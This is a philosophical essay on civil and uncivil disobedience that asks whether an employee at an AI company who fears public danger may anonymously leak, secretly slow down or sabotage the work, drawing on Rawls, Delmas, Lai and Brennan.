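# Uncivil Disobedience and Covert Resistance by Technology Employees

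## Civil disobedience and what makes disobedience uncivil

In civil disobedience, people openly break a law, for reasons of conscience, to change a law or policy they think unjust. Philosophers have mostly discussed it as a matter between citizens and their state, but a related question can arise at work. If an employee believes that an AI company is endangering the public, may they resist in secret by leaking documents anonymously, deliberately working badly, or damaging the work itself? On the standard liberal theory, such resistance seems hard to justify, because openness is part of what separates a principled lawbreaker from an ordinary offender. Some philosophers, including Candice Delmas in her Cambridge Elements survey *Civil and Uncivil Disobedience* (2026), think that secret disobedience is sometimes justified too.

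### Rawls's definition and his conditions

The standard theory of civil disobedience dates from the American protests of the late 1950s to the early 1970s against nuclear weapons, segregation and the Vietnam War. The philosophers who developed it broadly sympathised with these causes and worried about disorder. Most later writers either start from or attack the definition John Rawls gives in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from his book *A Theory of Justice*. He calls civil disobedience a "public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually with the aim of changing a law or government policy.

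Rawls calls civil disobedience "political" because the protesters appeal to principles of justice that the community already shares. Religious conviction may support their case but cannot be its basis, and neither can self-interest alone. He calls it "public" because they act openly and give fair notice; he compares the act to a speech and says it is not covert. They also accept the legal consequences, which he thinks helps to show "fidelity to law", a respect for the legal order as a whole even while breaking one of its laws. The law they break need not be the one they oppose. For example, opponents of a foreign policy cannot disobey it directly, so they may trespass or block traffic instead.

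Rawls then gives three conditions for justified civil disobedience.

- The target should be a serious and clear injustice, typically one that has lasted a long time. He has in mind cases such as a minority that cannot vote or own property. Tax policy does not normally qualify, because reasonable people disagree about its effects and find it hard to keep their own interests out of the judgment.
- Disobedience should be a last resort. This does not mean that protesters must have used up every legal means, since they could always make one more speech. It is enough that past appeals have shown the majority to be immovable or apathetic.
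- Groups with equally good grievances should coordinate. If all of them broke the law at once, respect for a just constitution might collapse, so they owe it to one another to keep the total amount of disobedience within limits.

He treats these as presumptions that extreme cases can override, and he adds that protesters must also consider injury to innocent third parties.

Even without secrecy, a worried AI employee would have trouble meeting the first condition, because her concern usually rests on a disputed forecast about a technology rather than a visible denial of equal rights. Philosophers had a similar dispute over nuclear weapons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, Ronald Dworkin thought anti-nuclear disobedience unjustified insofar as it rested on judgments about policy and not on fundamental principles, and Robert Goodin replied that the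 line between justice and policy is flimsy and arbitrary. Neither was writing about AI companies, so applying their dispute here is an inference. If it does carry over, then on Dworkin's view even a fully open, lawbreaking protest against a dangerous AI project would be hard to defend.

Rawls's definition excludes covert acts from civil disobedience, but it does not settle whether they are ever right. He designed the theory for one special case, a nearly just democracy whose citizens accept the constitution as legitimate. He says that militant resistance, whose practitioners may try to evade the penalty, is surely justified in some circumstances, but he leaves those circumstances aside.

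### The four marks of civility

Delmas summarizes the liberal account in four marks of civility: publicity, nonviolence, non-evasion and decorum. Rawls names the first three, and Delmas adds decorum because she thinks people apply it without saying so.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes five things that writers have meant by *publicity*: acting in the open, acting under one's own name, warning the authorities beforehand, taking responsibility, and appealing to shared principles of justice. An act can meet some of these conditions without meeting all of them. A person who copies documents in secret and gives her name a week later has taken responsibility, though she neither acted openly nor warned anyone. Many theorists no longer require advance warning, because it can make the act impossible. Activists who announce a trespass on a military base, for example, will be stopped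 at the gate.

*Nonviolence* rules out physical force against people. Most liberal theorists think it also rules out damage to property, but some think that minor, well-aimed damage can be nonviolent, and others treat property damage as a third category that needs its own assessment. Whether sabotage counts as violent therefore depends on which of these views one accepts.

Delmas proposes *non-evasion* in place of the older idea that civil disobedients must accept punishment. She points out that most protesters never reach a trial, because prosecutors drop the charges or courts dismiss them, so a test based only on accepting the sentence would not apply to most of them. Under non-evasion, protesters must risk arrest by breaking the law publicly, submit to arrest or resist it only passively, cooperate while in custody, appear in court when summoned, and respect the rules of the courtroom.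 They may still plead not guilty and complain about the sentence.

*Decorum* means behaving in ways that one's society recognises as dignified and respectful. The evidence that civility requires it is indirect. Some protests by the Russian group Pussy Riot and by the AIDS activists of ACT UP were public, nonviolent and non-evasive, yet many people refused to call them civil, apparently because the protesters shouted opponents down, used offensive language or showed disrespect at religious sites.

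Delmas's earlier book, *A Duty to Resist*, counts disobedience as uncivil if it has any one of four features: being covert, evasive, violent or offensive, according to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In the 2026 survey, she says that failing one criterion of civility is *usually* enough. She also adopts the philosopher José Medina's point that civility comes in degrees and depends on one's standpoint. Her best example is from 1999, when union farmers in the French town of Millau dismantled a half-built McDonald's, at great cost to its owners. The French public still tends to regard this as a model of civil disobedience, but Delmas has no doubt that American authorities would have called it terrorism.

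Here, an act of principled disobedience is "uncivil" if it lacks one of the marks of civil disobedience, whether or not the person was right to do it.

### Refusing, leaking and breaking the rules at work

Several other kinds of dissent are similar to civil disobedience, and an employee is more likely to engage in one of them.

Conscientious refusal is one. Rawls defines it as noncompliance with a more or less direct legal order, and his examples include the Jehovah's Witnesses who would not salute the flag. They wanted no part in the ceremony and were not trying to persuade the majority to abolish it. Because the order is addressed to a particular person, the authorities normally know that she has refused. Where she can hide it, Rawls speaks of "conscientious evasion", and his example is the secret violation of a fugitive slave law. He says little more about it, which is a pity, because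 secret noncompliance by someone who has given up on persuasion is close to what a dissenting employee might have in mind. (A manager's instruction is not a legal order, so the parallel is loose.)

In *Justifying Uncivil Disobedience*, Ten-Herng Lai borrows Delmas's definition of government whistleblowing as acquiring and disclosing classified information without authorisation in order to expose suspected illegal or unethical conduct by the state. A familiar example is Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked documents on surveillance by the US National Security Agency in 2013. A company's secrets are not classified in this sense. An employee can also blow the whistle without breaking any law, by reporting a hazard to a regulator through a channel that the law provides.

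The philosophical literature is mainly about lawbreaking, which most writers regard as more serious than an ordinary breach of workplace rules. An engineer who criticises her employer's product online, against company policy, may lose her job, but she has typically committed no offence. The two kinds of breach can overlap, because the law often backs a company's rules. A file that company policy forbids her to share, for example, may also be a trade secret. Philosophers use the term "rule departure" for cases in which officials decline, for reasons of conscience, to carry out a duty of their office, as when jurors refuse to convict someone under an unjust law. This resembles the employee's position more than a sit-in does, although the term usually covers only people who act for the state.

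People confuse hidden slowdowns with the kind of protest that Bulman-Pozen and Pozen (2015) describe in *Uncivil Obedience*, in which dissenters follow the rules so exactly that their compliance becomes a nuisance. In their example, a group of California drivers protested against the 55-mile-an-hour speed limit by driving at that speed on the freeway, which left the highway patrol with little it could do to them. Markovits (2016), in *Civility, Rule-Following, and the Authority of Law*, calls this hypercompliance and contrasts it with civil disobedience, whose practitioners break the law and do not try to escape punishment. Employees who work to rule do something similar when they observe every regulation until output drops. Unlike an employee who secretly works badly and depends on her colleagues' belief that she is working as usual, they can truthfully say that they did what the rules required.

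### Stretching "civil" or defending the uncivil

Someone who admires an act that fails the liberal test can argue that the test is too narrow and the act was civil, or grant that the act was uncivil and defend it anyway. Philosophers have done both, and the case they argue about most often is Snowden's.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kimberley Brownlee and William Scheuerman both count Edward Snowden's leak as civil disobedience because, although he took the documents covertly, he later put his name to the leak and justified it in public. Brownlee judges civility by an attempt to communicate and a willingness to bear the risks of one's convictions, while Scheuerman judges it by fidelity to law and commitment to a shared political project. Robin Celikates, a theorist of radical democracy, defines civility much more broadly. He considers an act civil if the people who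 do it are acting as citizens who still recognise some bond with their opponents, and he excludes only military or quasi-military action. On this view, disobedience can be civil even if it involves masks, covert preparation or property damage.

Broader definitions of civil disobedience offer only limited support to employees who resist in secret. Brownlee and Scheuerman do not require the employee to act openly, but their defense of Snowden relies on his having come forward afterwards, so it does little to justify a leaker who never intends to do so. Celikates accepts anonymity but defines civil disobedience as a collective act of protest, which excludes a lone engineer who deliberately works slowly and hopes nobody notices.

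Delmas instead keeps the ordinary meaning of civil disobedience, for reasons she describes as pragmatic. Most people still understand civil disobedience to be open, peaceful and respectful, and they tend to hear special pleading when theorists call a covert leak "civil". She thinks it more useful, for now, to argue directly that some uncivil acts are justified. She does acknowledge the appeal of a broader definition. Calling an act civil disobedience places it beside the acts of Gandhi, Rosa Parks and Martin Luther King, and she thinks anyone who persuades others to accept the label has nearly finished justifying the act.

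Lai also defends uncivil disobedience, and he defines it so as to stay out of the quarrel: it is any illegal political act that fails the standard of civility, however generously one draws that standard. He considers whistleblowing uncivil, since whistleblowers plan covertly and try to avoid punishment, but allows that some idealised versions might pass. (An earlier writer, Jennet Kirkpatrick, had kept the term for violent acts, such as the 1854 attempt by an abolitionist crowd to free the captured fugitive Anthony Burns, in which a guard died.)

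Scheuerman objects to the category of "uncivil disobedience" because, he argues, it means little more than "not civil disobedience", on a narrow and controversial definition of civil disobedience. It lumps together rude but peaceful protest, whistleblowing, sabotage, vigilantism and armed resistance, when we need to know which of these is acceptable in which situation. In his introduction to *The Cambridge Companion to Civil Disobedience*, he also recalls that critics once found uncivil elements in movements that everybody now treats as models of civil disobedience.

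Erin Pineda objects on historical grounds that the liberal account is sanitised, too narrow and too demanding, and that it distorts what past activists did. In her view, theorists who set up a separate "uncivil" category make it harder to recover the subversive meaning that civil disobedience once had. Pineda (2026), in *Beyond (and Before) the Transnational Turn*, similarly argues that people who see civil disobedience as tied to the nation-state and liberal democracy mistake one version of its twentieth-century history for the whole.

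Delmas replies to Pineda that labelling acts uncivil exposes how the powerful use calls for civility to silence their critics, and so does not leave the sanitised picture in place. She agrees with much of what Scheuerman says, accepting that uncivil acts are united only by the marks they lack, that no blanket defence of them is possible, and that there is no general moral right to uncivil disobedience. Each type therefore needs its own ethics, with its own defining features and conditions of justification, and each act must still be judged in its context. For example, a defence of doctors who secretly provide abortions where the law forbids them has almost no bearing on whether smashing windows in a riot is justified.

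This seems right, and it narrows the dispute. If the label has no bearing on whether an act is justified, Scheuerman and Delmas both have to examine leaks and sabotage separately, each on its own merits. They still disagree about fidelity to law. Scheuerman makes it a defining feature of the disobedience he defends. Delmas thinks that people who lack it can also act justifiably, and she cites the anonymous activists who burgled an FBI office and exposed the bureau's illegal COINTELPRO programme. The activists did not trust the government or see themselves as loyal to its laws, and the exposure ended the programme.

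### Three secret acts

If each type needs its own ethics, "secret resistance at an AI company" is too broad a category to judge as a whole, because it covers at least three kinds of act. None of the philosophers above was writing about employees of AI companies, so the classification below is an inference from their categories.

Anonymous disclosure means releasing information about suspected wrongdoing or danger while concealing who released it. It is the closest of the three to civil disobedience because the message may reach the public, who can examine and debate it, and it may well appeal to principles they share. But the discloser does not meet the requirement to act under her own name or, if she has broken a law, the requirement of non-evasion. Whether she has broken a law depends on what she released and to whom.

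A hidden slowdown means deliberately doing less or worse work while appearing to work normally. It conveys no message and succeeds only while nobody detects it. It may also be legal, breaching only a contract or trust, in which case it is not disobedience in the philosophers' sense. The broader term "covert resistance" fits better. It means principled opposition that hides who is behind it, or that it is happening at all, from the people it opposes. The closest concept in liberal theory is probably Rawls's conscientious evasion.

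Sabotage means deliberately damaging or corrupting an organisation's work or systems. It is usually illegal, and it does not meet the publicity criterion for civil disobedience or, on the stricter reading, the nonviolence criterion. Some saboteurs are more secretive than others. When members of the environmental group Earth First! drove metal stakes into trees in Oregon in 1983 to make them useless as timber, they acted secretly, but they gave notice of what they had done and tied yellow ribbons to some of the trees so that loggers would not be hurt. A saboteur who conceals the damage as well as her name gives no such warning, so people who keep using the damaged system face a risk they do not know about.

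## How the duty to obey the law can support covert disobedience

Many philosophers think that people in a reasonably just state have a moral duty to obey its laws. They usually call this duty *pro tanto*, meaning that it has weight but can be outweighed by stronger reasons. Delmas, in *A Duty to Resist* (2018), and Lai argue that the reasons for this duty sometimes favour breaking the law covertly, even though the duty itself seems an obvious objection to doing so.

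### Delmas's argument

Delmas thinks philosophers have made too much depend on whether a state is legitimate. On the usual view, citizens of a legitimate state must obey and may at most disobey civilly, while subjects of an illegitimate one owe it nothing and may go as far as revolution. But philosophers disagree deeply about whether the large Western democracies are legitimate, so she offers an argument meant to hold either way. In numbered steps, it runs roughly like this:

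1. If people have a duty to obey the law, they have it because obedience serves a more basic moral principle. The main candidates are the natural duty of justice, fairness, the duty to rescue people in danger (the "Samaritan duty") and the obligations of membership in a political community.
2. These principles bind people whether or not the law serves them.
3. Under serious injustice, obeying the law may do nothing for the principle, or work against it, while resisting the injustice serves it.
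4. So anyone who accepts one of these principles must also accept a duty to resist injustice.
5. In some circumstances, covert or otherwise uncivil lawbreaking serves the principle better than either obedience or civil disobedience does.
6. So people may sometimes fulfil their duty to resist through uncivil disobedience, and the duty may sometimes require it.

The argument does not depend on there being a duty to obey the law. Philosophical anarchists deny that there is one, but those who think fairness or rescue creates real obligations still have to answer steps 2 to 6. Delmas also does not see herself as opposing those who defend the duty. On most accounts the duty lapses under serious injustice, and she aims to explain what people owe one another when it does. She admits that the two sides could disagree when it is unclear whether an injustice is serious enough to cancel the duty. The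 case of a worried AI employee would probably be unclear in this way, though Delmas does not discuss such a case.

She defines resistance broadly enough to include most of what such an employee might do. It can be legal or illegal, visible or covert, individual or collective, and its target can be a private body such as a university or a corporation. Someone who wants to justify an act that meets this definition still has to point to an injustice.

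### What each of the four principles supports

The natural duty of justice is "natural" because people have it without having promised or joined anything. As Chris Bertram explains in his review on the blog Crooked Timber, it requires them to comply with just institutions and to help create such institutions where they are missing, at least if the burden on them is reasonable. Delmas infers that people must also challenge institutions that have gone wrong, such as when officials approve misconduct or governments keep the public ignorant of things it plainly ought to know. Her example of covert action here, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is Snowden's leak. When part of the wrong is that the public does not know, telling the public directly corrects that part, so of the four principles, this one seems to give anonymous disclosure its most natural support.

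Fairness requires people who benefit from a cooperative scheme to do their share of the work. If the scheme is itself unfair, doing one's share only keeps it going. Bertram compares such a scheme to an extortion racket, whose members have no obligation to do their share and should be trying to put things right for the victims. Delmas thinks that leaving, the simplest response, is often too burdensome and sometimes wrong, because the scheme's beneficiaries may be needed to change it. Paying back the benefits can be too complicated. The remaining option is to work for radical reform, which may require resistance.

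The covert example for this principle is less convincing. In *Candice Delmas*, a review of the book, Greenwood-Reeves (2019) imagines immigration agents who unjustly round up undocumented migrants and hold them in appalling conditions. Citizens may then have to shelter the migrants or deceive the agents. Perhaps so, but the danger to the migrants makes the case persuasive, and the helper's share in an unfair scheme adds little. Delmas's remark about leaving is more relevant to an employee, who draws a salary from the project she objects to and may wonder whether to resign. It gives her a reason to stay and press for change, but not yet a reason to secretly work badly while she stays.

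The Samaritan duty requires people to rescue others from grave danger when they can do so without excessive risk or burden. The philosopher Christopher Wellman derives the duty to obey the law from it. He argues that everyone would live in peril without a state, that the state rescues them all, and that each person's obedience is a small and fair contribution to the rescue. Delmas replies that actual states leave some people in danger and even forbid others to help them. In *All About Incivility*, a 2019 interview in NU Political Review, she described activists who illegally give migrants shelter, clothing, transport and legal aid, including some who help them reach Canada. People who helped runaway slaves escape in the nineteenth century did much the same.

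Delmas says that this work is *necessarily* covert, and this seems to be the book's best case for secrecy. A helper who announces the address of the safe house betrays the people inside it. She also doesn't need to persuade anyone, because the rescue succeeds even if the law never changes.

Greenwood-Reeves points out that Delmas stretches the duty, however. On the familiar version, I must help the person drowning in front of me. On hers, people must also help those whose plight they merely know about, wherever they are, including victims of social structures. The further the duty stretches, the less the case looks like hiding a fugitive. An employee who secretly slows a dangerous project could say that she is rescuing people, but she could not name them, and the disaster might never come. (The application to AI is an inference, here and in the examples below.)

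Under the last principle, political association, people have obligations to their political community because they are members of it, much as they do to their family. Delmas draws on Ronald Dworkin's idea of dignity, which people realise by making authentic choices in a society built on mutual respect. When a society denies some people that respect, both they and their fellow members have reason to resist. Bertram found this principle the hardest of the four to grasp. He thinks it covers two different cases, and he wonders whether Delmas should have listed five principles. In the first case, people lack a civic status they are due, such as citizens who lose the vote after a felony conviction. In the second, others fail to treat them as human beings at all.

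This principle also gives the least support to secrecy, because people who want others to recognise their standing usually have to act publicly. One of her examples is Bobby Sands, the Irish republican prisoner who died on hunger strike in 1981, and a hunger strike is useless if nobody hears of it.

### Delmas's limits on uncivil disobedience

The second chapter of the book, *In Defense of Uncivil Disobedience*, puts constraints on both the goals of uncivil disobedience and the way people carry it out. In Greenwood-Reeves's account of them, resisters should respect:

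- other people's basic interests, including life and physical integrity;
- pluralism and the equal standing of all citizens, whatever their race or faith;
- the system of fundamental rights within the constitutional order.

He takes this to exclude violence against people in most circumstances, while leaving room for sabotage of property in some.

In the NU Political Review interview, Delmas added that the cause must be worthwhile and the method reasonably related to it. The method need not always cause as little disturbance as possible, since people who stage illegal street theatre, for example, want the greatest effect they can get. But anyone who resorts to violence has to show that it is necessary and proportionate. Her example of unjustified uncivil disobedience is the Ku Klux Klan. Its members acted on sincerely held principles, but their terrorising of Black Americans was abhorrent.

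None of the constraints on Greenwood-Reeves's list concerns secrecy as such, so a covert act that serves a good cause and does not interfere with anyone's basic interests could satisfy all of them. Delmas also has a stricter account of government leaks, which she calls "political vigilantism". In her 2026 survey, she denies that people have a general moral right to uncivil disobedience.

Some philosophers believe that people have a right to civil disobedience even when their cause is mistaken, much as they have a right to express mistaken opinions. If the danger from an AI company turned out to be imaginary, someone who had openly blocked its entrance could appeal to that right, but an employee who had secretly sabotaged its work could not, although she might deserve some understanding.

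### Lai's argument from civil to uncivil disobedience

Lai reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument, which leaves open whether justified disobedience is obligatory or merely permissible. He argues against what he calls the Orthodox View, which combines two claims about reasonably just societies.

- The Positive Thesis is that civil disobedience is justified insofar as, *and because*, it responds correctly to the considerations behind the pro tanto duty to obey the law.
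- The Negative Thesis is that uncivil disobedience is never justified.

Philosophers have explained these considerations in two ways. On *substantive* accounts, obedience achieves something valuable. Wellman argues that it helps rescue others, Rawls that it supports just institutions, and Joseph Raz that people act on the reasons that apply to them more reliably by following the law than by trusting their own judgment. On *procedural* accounts, the law deserves obedience because of how it was made, for instance through a democratic process in which all the relevant points of view were heard.

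Whichever account is right, real laws sometimes fall short of the value that is supposed to make them binding. Defenders of civil disobedience say that breaking the law may then serve that value better than obeying it. Lai agrees, and points out that they reach this conclusion without appealing to civility. If serving the value justifies a sit-in, it also justifies a secret leak in situations where the leak would serve the value better than either obedience or a sit-in. So either uncivil disobedience is sometimes justified in a reasonably just society, or civil disobedience never is, which hardly anyone in this debate wants to accept.

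Lai's most useful example is hidden state misconduct. The law forbids officials to reveal it, so obeying the law helps the misconduct continue. A sit-in outside the ministry will not help much if the public doesn't know about the misconduct, but a leak might. Lai thinks procedural accounts also support leaks, because citizens need information to make decisions.

Sabotage is harder to reconcile with procedural accounts, since the saboteur imposes a result instead of contributing to a discussion. Lai has three replies. The law that protects the target may itself come from a bad process, for instance if legislators listened only to polluting companies. Officials may be ignoring a democratically made law, in which case direct action enforces it, and Lai's example is the Sea Shepherd campaigns against illegal whaling. Finally, the threat of disruption may stop powerful groups from abandoning democratic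 procedures whenever it suits them. All three replies depend on something being wrong with the process, so they don't justify sabotage by someone whose complaint is that the legislature heard the arguments about AI risk and drew the wrong conclusion.

### Is there something special about civility?

A defender of the Orthodox View can answer that disobedience must also be civil to be justified, so an uncivil act may be wrong even if it serves the right values. Lai considers the possible reasons for this requirement, which are that civil disobedients are nonviolent, accept the legal consequences, act publicly and follow their conscience. He argues that none of these makes civil disobedience uniquely justifiable.

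Lai's discussion of publicity bears most directly on covert resistance. He separates "identity publicity", where people know who did something, from "anonymous publicity", where they know only that somebody did it. He thinks publicity matters because people should be answerable for what they do and should hear what others think of it. But an anonymous leaker can still read the public's praise or condemnation of the leak in the newspapers, and she will know it is meant for her. Lai concludes that only anonymous publicity has moral importance.

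This reply helps the anonymous discloser, but not everyone who resists in secret. A hidden slowdown has neither kind of publicity, so the public cannot judge it. Lai does not discuss such cases, and he does not say that an act without anonymous publicity is always wrong, since the rescuers of fugitives often had none. Still, anyone who used his argument to defend a hidden slowdown could not rely on this reply.

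One could also defend the Orthodox View by limiting its scope. A. John Simmons observes that Rawls's theory applies only to nearly just societies, and perhaps none exists. Uncivil disobedience might then be justified in every existing country but still be wrong in a reasonably just one. Lai thinks this concedes too little, because even reasonably just societies may have flaws that civil disobedience is badly suited to fix, such as concealed misconduct or an urgent environmental hazard.

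### Necessity, proportionality and who bears the cost

Lai holds that all disobedience, civil or uncivil, must do more than serve a good value. It must be *necessary* to deal with the problem effectively, and the burden or harm it imposes must be *proportionate* to the severity of the injustice. An employee who could report a hazard to a regulator, and has good reason to expect the regulator to act, would fail the necessity test however grave the hazard was.

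Lai denies that uncivil acts always do more damage than civil ones and so always fail the second test. Protesters who occupy an airport runway may be civil and still disrupt flights around the world, whereas a leak often does no more than embarrass a government. He is right that civil acts can do great damage, but he is too relaxed about leaks. Delmas says that people who leak state secrets pose risks to national security, and Greenwood-Reeves worries about the safety of ordinary citizens. A leak from an AI company could also do harm if the documents explained how to do something dangerous.

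Lai's more important point is that proportionality depends on who bears the burden, an idea he borrows from the ethics of self-defence and war. If someone must bear a burden to stop a wrong, it is better that the people responsible do, and those who acted freely and knowingly can be made to bear more than innocent people can. Jeff McMahan calls proportionality *narrow* when it concerns harm to people who may have made themselves liable to it by their actions, and *wide* when it concerns harm to people who have not. The same amount of damage can therefore be acceptable when it falls on the wrongdoer but not when it falls on bystanders. Lai even suspects that uncivil acts aimed at the culpable are often preferable to civil ones that inconvenience everybody.

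Suppose an engineer secretly damages a system because she believes her company is using it recklessly, but hospitals use the same system. If the company is culpable, its losses may count for less in the narrow calculation, but any harm to the patients, who have done nothing wrong, counts in full in the wide one. The company's losses are also hard to assess. Lai describes the culpable as those who "freely and knowingly" engage in wrongdoing, which may not fit executives who sincerely believe their project is safe and have broken no law. If it doesn't, the engineer could not give their losses as little weight as those of a company that had hidden a known danger. She may also have to count harm to her colleagues if they end up repairing the damage or taking the blame.

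### Does "sometimes justified" help anyone decide?

Neither Lai nor Delmas tells people exactly what to do. Lai says he is not trying to decide which types of uncivil disobedience are justifiable. Delmas defends a duty, but an *imperfect* one, which leaves people some choice about when and how to fulfil it. In *A Duty to Resist* she says that it does not demand heroic self-sacrifice, though it does forbid doing nothing where that amounts to supporting an unjust status quo. What someone ought to do depends on the injustice and on their position in relation to it. Bertram notes that people sometimes have no such choice. Those who see racial abuse on a bus, for example, should step in immediately if they can do so without serious burden or danger.

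Delmas comes closest to the employee's situation when she writes, in a long list of present-day obligations, that people should document and report wrongdoing they witness, "sometimes even when we are legally prohibited from doing so." The list does not include secretly working badly, although she counts slowdowns in general as a form of resistance. Since the duty is imperfect, an employee could presumably also meet it by resigning, campaigning or giving evidence to legislators. Showing that the employee *must* resist in secret would take a further argument.

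Rawls's conditions for civil disobedience also call for judgment, so this objection does not apply only to Delmas and Lai. But people who protest openly can learn from others that they have judged badly. Delmas considers this kind of correction very important. In the interview she called resistance a collective task and said that people should talk to one another "all the time", partly to discover their moral blind spots. An underground network that shelters migrants can have these conversations while staying hidden from the police, but a lone employee with a secret cannot easily do so, since any colleague she consults might expose her. So although Delmas's theory allows covert resistance, it gives some reason to be wary of it when one person acts alone.

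### Does it license too much?

Delmas deliberately leaves "injustice" broad. Following Amartya Sen, she thinks it is easier to recognise injustices than to agree on what justice is, so she starts from cases that most theories would condemn, such as violations of fundamental rights, violent treatment and unequal access to political representation. She knows that people can be wrong about what is unjust. White civilians and officials in the American South, for example, actively resisted racial integration, which they considered unjust. Metamorf, a commenter on Bertram's review, concluded that the theory gives everyone the same licence to disobey, since everyone thinks their own conception of justice is correct.

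The reply is that resistance is justified only by a real injustice, not by the belief that one exists. The segregationists had no such justification because they were wrong about justice. This is true, but an employee deciding what to do cannot check her own beliefs from the outside. Delmas's other reply, as Greenwood-Reeves reports it, is that people who think about morality will sometimes err, but sincere and well-informed inquiry is still better than arbitrary obedience.

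Greenwood-Reeves suggests that Raz's theory is a harder challenge to Delmas. On that theory, an authority is legitimate if people do better by following its directives than by working things out for themselves. Its directives then replace the reasons behind them, even when a particular directive is misguided. In step 2 of her argument, Delmas invites people to look past the law to justice or fairness, which on Raz's theory would be the mistake that authority exists to prevent. Delmas can answer that hardly anyone thinks legitimate authority extends to serious injustice. But that brings back the question of who identifies serious injustice, and one person's judgment of a disputed technical forecast may well be worse than an institution's.

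Raz's argument works only where the authority has a view worth deferring to, though, so it matters which law she is breaking. A general trade secrets law contains no judgment about whether one company's unreleased system is dangerous, so it is hard to see how deferring to it would improve the employee's judgment on that question. If a regulator had examined the system and approved it, she would have much more reason to defer.

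Even so, a possible future accident differs from most of the injustices on Delmas's list, whose victims are already suffering. Her argument applies to a company that lawfully takes such a risk only if taking it is an injustice, which has to be shown separately.

### Other objections from reviewers

Bertram calls Delmas's view "very demanding", and Greenwood-Reeves asks how ordinary people could take on every overlapping injustice in the world. Delmas accepts that the duties are burdensome, but replies that obeying the law is burdensome too and that other pressing concerns can outweigh a duty to resist. This objection matters less for covert resistance than it might appear to, because people could still be permitted to resist even if Delmas asks too much in saying that they must.

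Greenwood-Reeves also raises Hannah Arendt's point that nobody can predict the long-term results of political action. A leak might endanger people years later in ways the leaker never imagined. Delmas answers that nobody can predict the long-term harm of deferring to unjust policies either. That seems fair, but it favours neither acting nor waiting. An employee who waits can usually still disclose later, whereas nobody can take back a leak once others have copied it.

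The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks who should decide whether to resist. Delmas writes mainly about what relatively privileged people owe to the oppressed. But the oppressed often suffer most of the harm when resistance goes wrong, so the reviewer thinks resistance is more naturally a right for them, to use when they judge the time has come. The reviewer also thinks outsiders should hesitate to start a fight on their behalf, and gives the example of Northern Ireland, where the Provisional IRA claimed to fight for nationalists while most nationalist voters kept supporting a nonviolent party.

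An AI employee who believes she is protecting the whole public has a version of this problem. She cannot ask everyone's permission, but she can disclose what she knows and let other people decide what to do about it. If she secretly slows or damages the work instead, she decides for them, and they may have wanted the technology despite the risk. Delmas could reply that rescuers do not normally hold a vote before acting. That reply is convincing when the danger is obvious and close, but much less so when reasonable people who have looked at the evidence disagree about whether there is any danger.

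The same reviewer finds Delmas's account of violence unsettled. Sometimes she treats it as defence against a threat, as when the Black Panthers protected Black Americans from attack. At other times she follows the anticolonial writer Frantz Fanon, who thought that a violent act could restore the dignity and self-confidence of the person committing it. Fanon's idea is of little use to someone who damages property and wants nobody to notice. That person could probably justify the damage only as a way of defending people from harm.

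## Deception and sabotage as defence of other people

Someone who secretly damages property needs a justification that does not depend on the public noticing. Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University's business school, tries to provide one in his book *When All Else Fails* (2019). He argues that people may lie, sabotage, steal or even kill to stop officials from committing serious injustices, and that they need not intend these acts to send a message.

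He illustrates the difference with marijuana laws, which he thinks are unjust. If a million people smoke openly on the National Mall, having arranged press coverage and agreed not to resist arrest, they are engaging in civil disobedience. If Ann has a few joints in her pocket and pepper-sprays the officer who tries to arrest her, she is defending herself. She does not want to change the law, so it makes little sense to criticise her for not addressing the public.

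### Moral parity and special immunity

Brennan thinks nearly everyone accepts what he calls the *special immunity thesis*. On this view, at least in a democracy, deceiving, sabotaging or attacking a government agent in defence of oneself or others must meet much stricter conditions than doing the same to a civilian. He instead defends the *moral parity thesis*, which holds that people may do these things to an official whenever they may do them to a civilian who is acting in the same way.

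He argues from pairs of cases. In one pair, four partygoers keep beating a drunk man after subduing him, and police officers do the same to a drunk driver. In another pair, Ann breaks into servers to publish evidence that everyone's phone calls are being secretly recorded, in one case by the mafia and in the other by the government. If Ann may intervene in the private case, we should presume she may in the official one until someone explains why the government's involvement matters.

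Most of the explanations Brennan considers apply equally to officials and private wrongdoers. Both may mean well. If a democracy's peaceful remedies would work just as well as force, nobody may use force against a civilian either. The ban on vigilantes mainly concerns punishing people afterwards. If it also means that people should leave protection to the police, Brennan finds that plausible only when the police are providing it or could easily be induced to.

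The remaining explanation is authority, the moral power to give others a duty to obey. Simone Sepe, a law professor, argues in a review also titled *When All Else Fails* that the book dismisses authority too quickly. If each person acted on a private conception of justice, the result would be deep disagreement and perhaps chaos. People who cannot agree about justice may still agree on fair procedures, which gives them a reason to defer to the outcomes of those procedures.

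In *Simone Sepe on When All Else Fails*, Brennan replies that a government could have authority to set speed limits without having authority to commit severe injustices, and that his critics must show that governments have the second kind of authority. He imagines that every American voter except him votes to drop a nuclear bomb on Tuvalu for no good reason, and argues that he would surely have no duty to go along with it. He adds that actual governments often fail to meet the conditions that democratic theorists set for authority.

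The reply works for Tuvalu, but Sepe had already made an exception for egregious injustice. Brennan and Sepe's disagreement is over cases where it is unclear whether there is a severe injustice, which is when people most need a procedure for settling the matter. Brennan's demand for a specific authority is easier to meet in those cases, because defenders of democratic procedures claim that the procedures have authority over disputed questions.

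### The conditions of defensive action

Brennan starts with English common law on killing in self-defence and Jeff McMahan's work on the ethics of killing. He then applies similar but less strict conditions to lying and sabotage, which usually do less harm. The defender must not be the aggressor. She must reasonably believe that someone faces imminent, severe harm or injustice, and that her act is necessary to prevent it.

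The threat must be wrongful and severe, so nobody may kill to avoid having mud thrown at them. It must also be imminent, but the defender need not wait until the last second. A captive with good reason to think her kidnapper will murder her on the sixth day may fight back on the first. The threat may also be indirect, as with a crime boss who has never killed anyone himself but is about to order another murder.

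A reasonable belief can be false. Brennan describes a man who shot a gang member who had been harassing him and was reaching into a pocket, apparently for a gun. The gang member was reaching for cigarettes, but the law exonerated the shooter. Some philosophers would say that such a mistake excuses the killing but does not justify it. Brennan follows the common law, under which the aggressor bears the risk of reasonable mistakes.

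Necessity requires only that the defender has no *good* alternative. She may shoot a gunman who is attacking children if shooting him has a 95 percent chance of saving them and a smoke screen has a 25 percent chance. When the chances are close, she must choose the least harmful method, which usually means choosing lying over sabotage or theft, and any of these over violence against a person. Her act also need not be certain to succeed. Brennan would permit killing a man to stop him throwing a grenade at children even if this had only a 1 percent chance of saving them.

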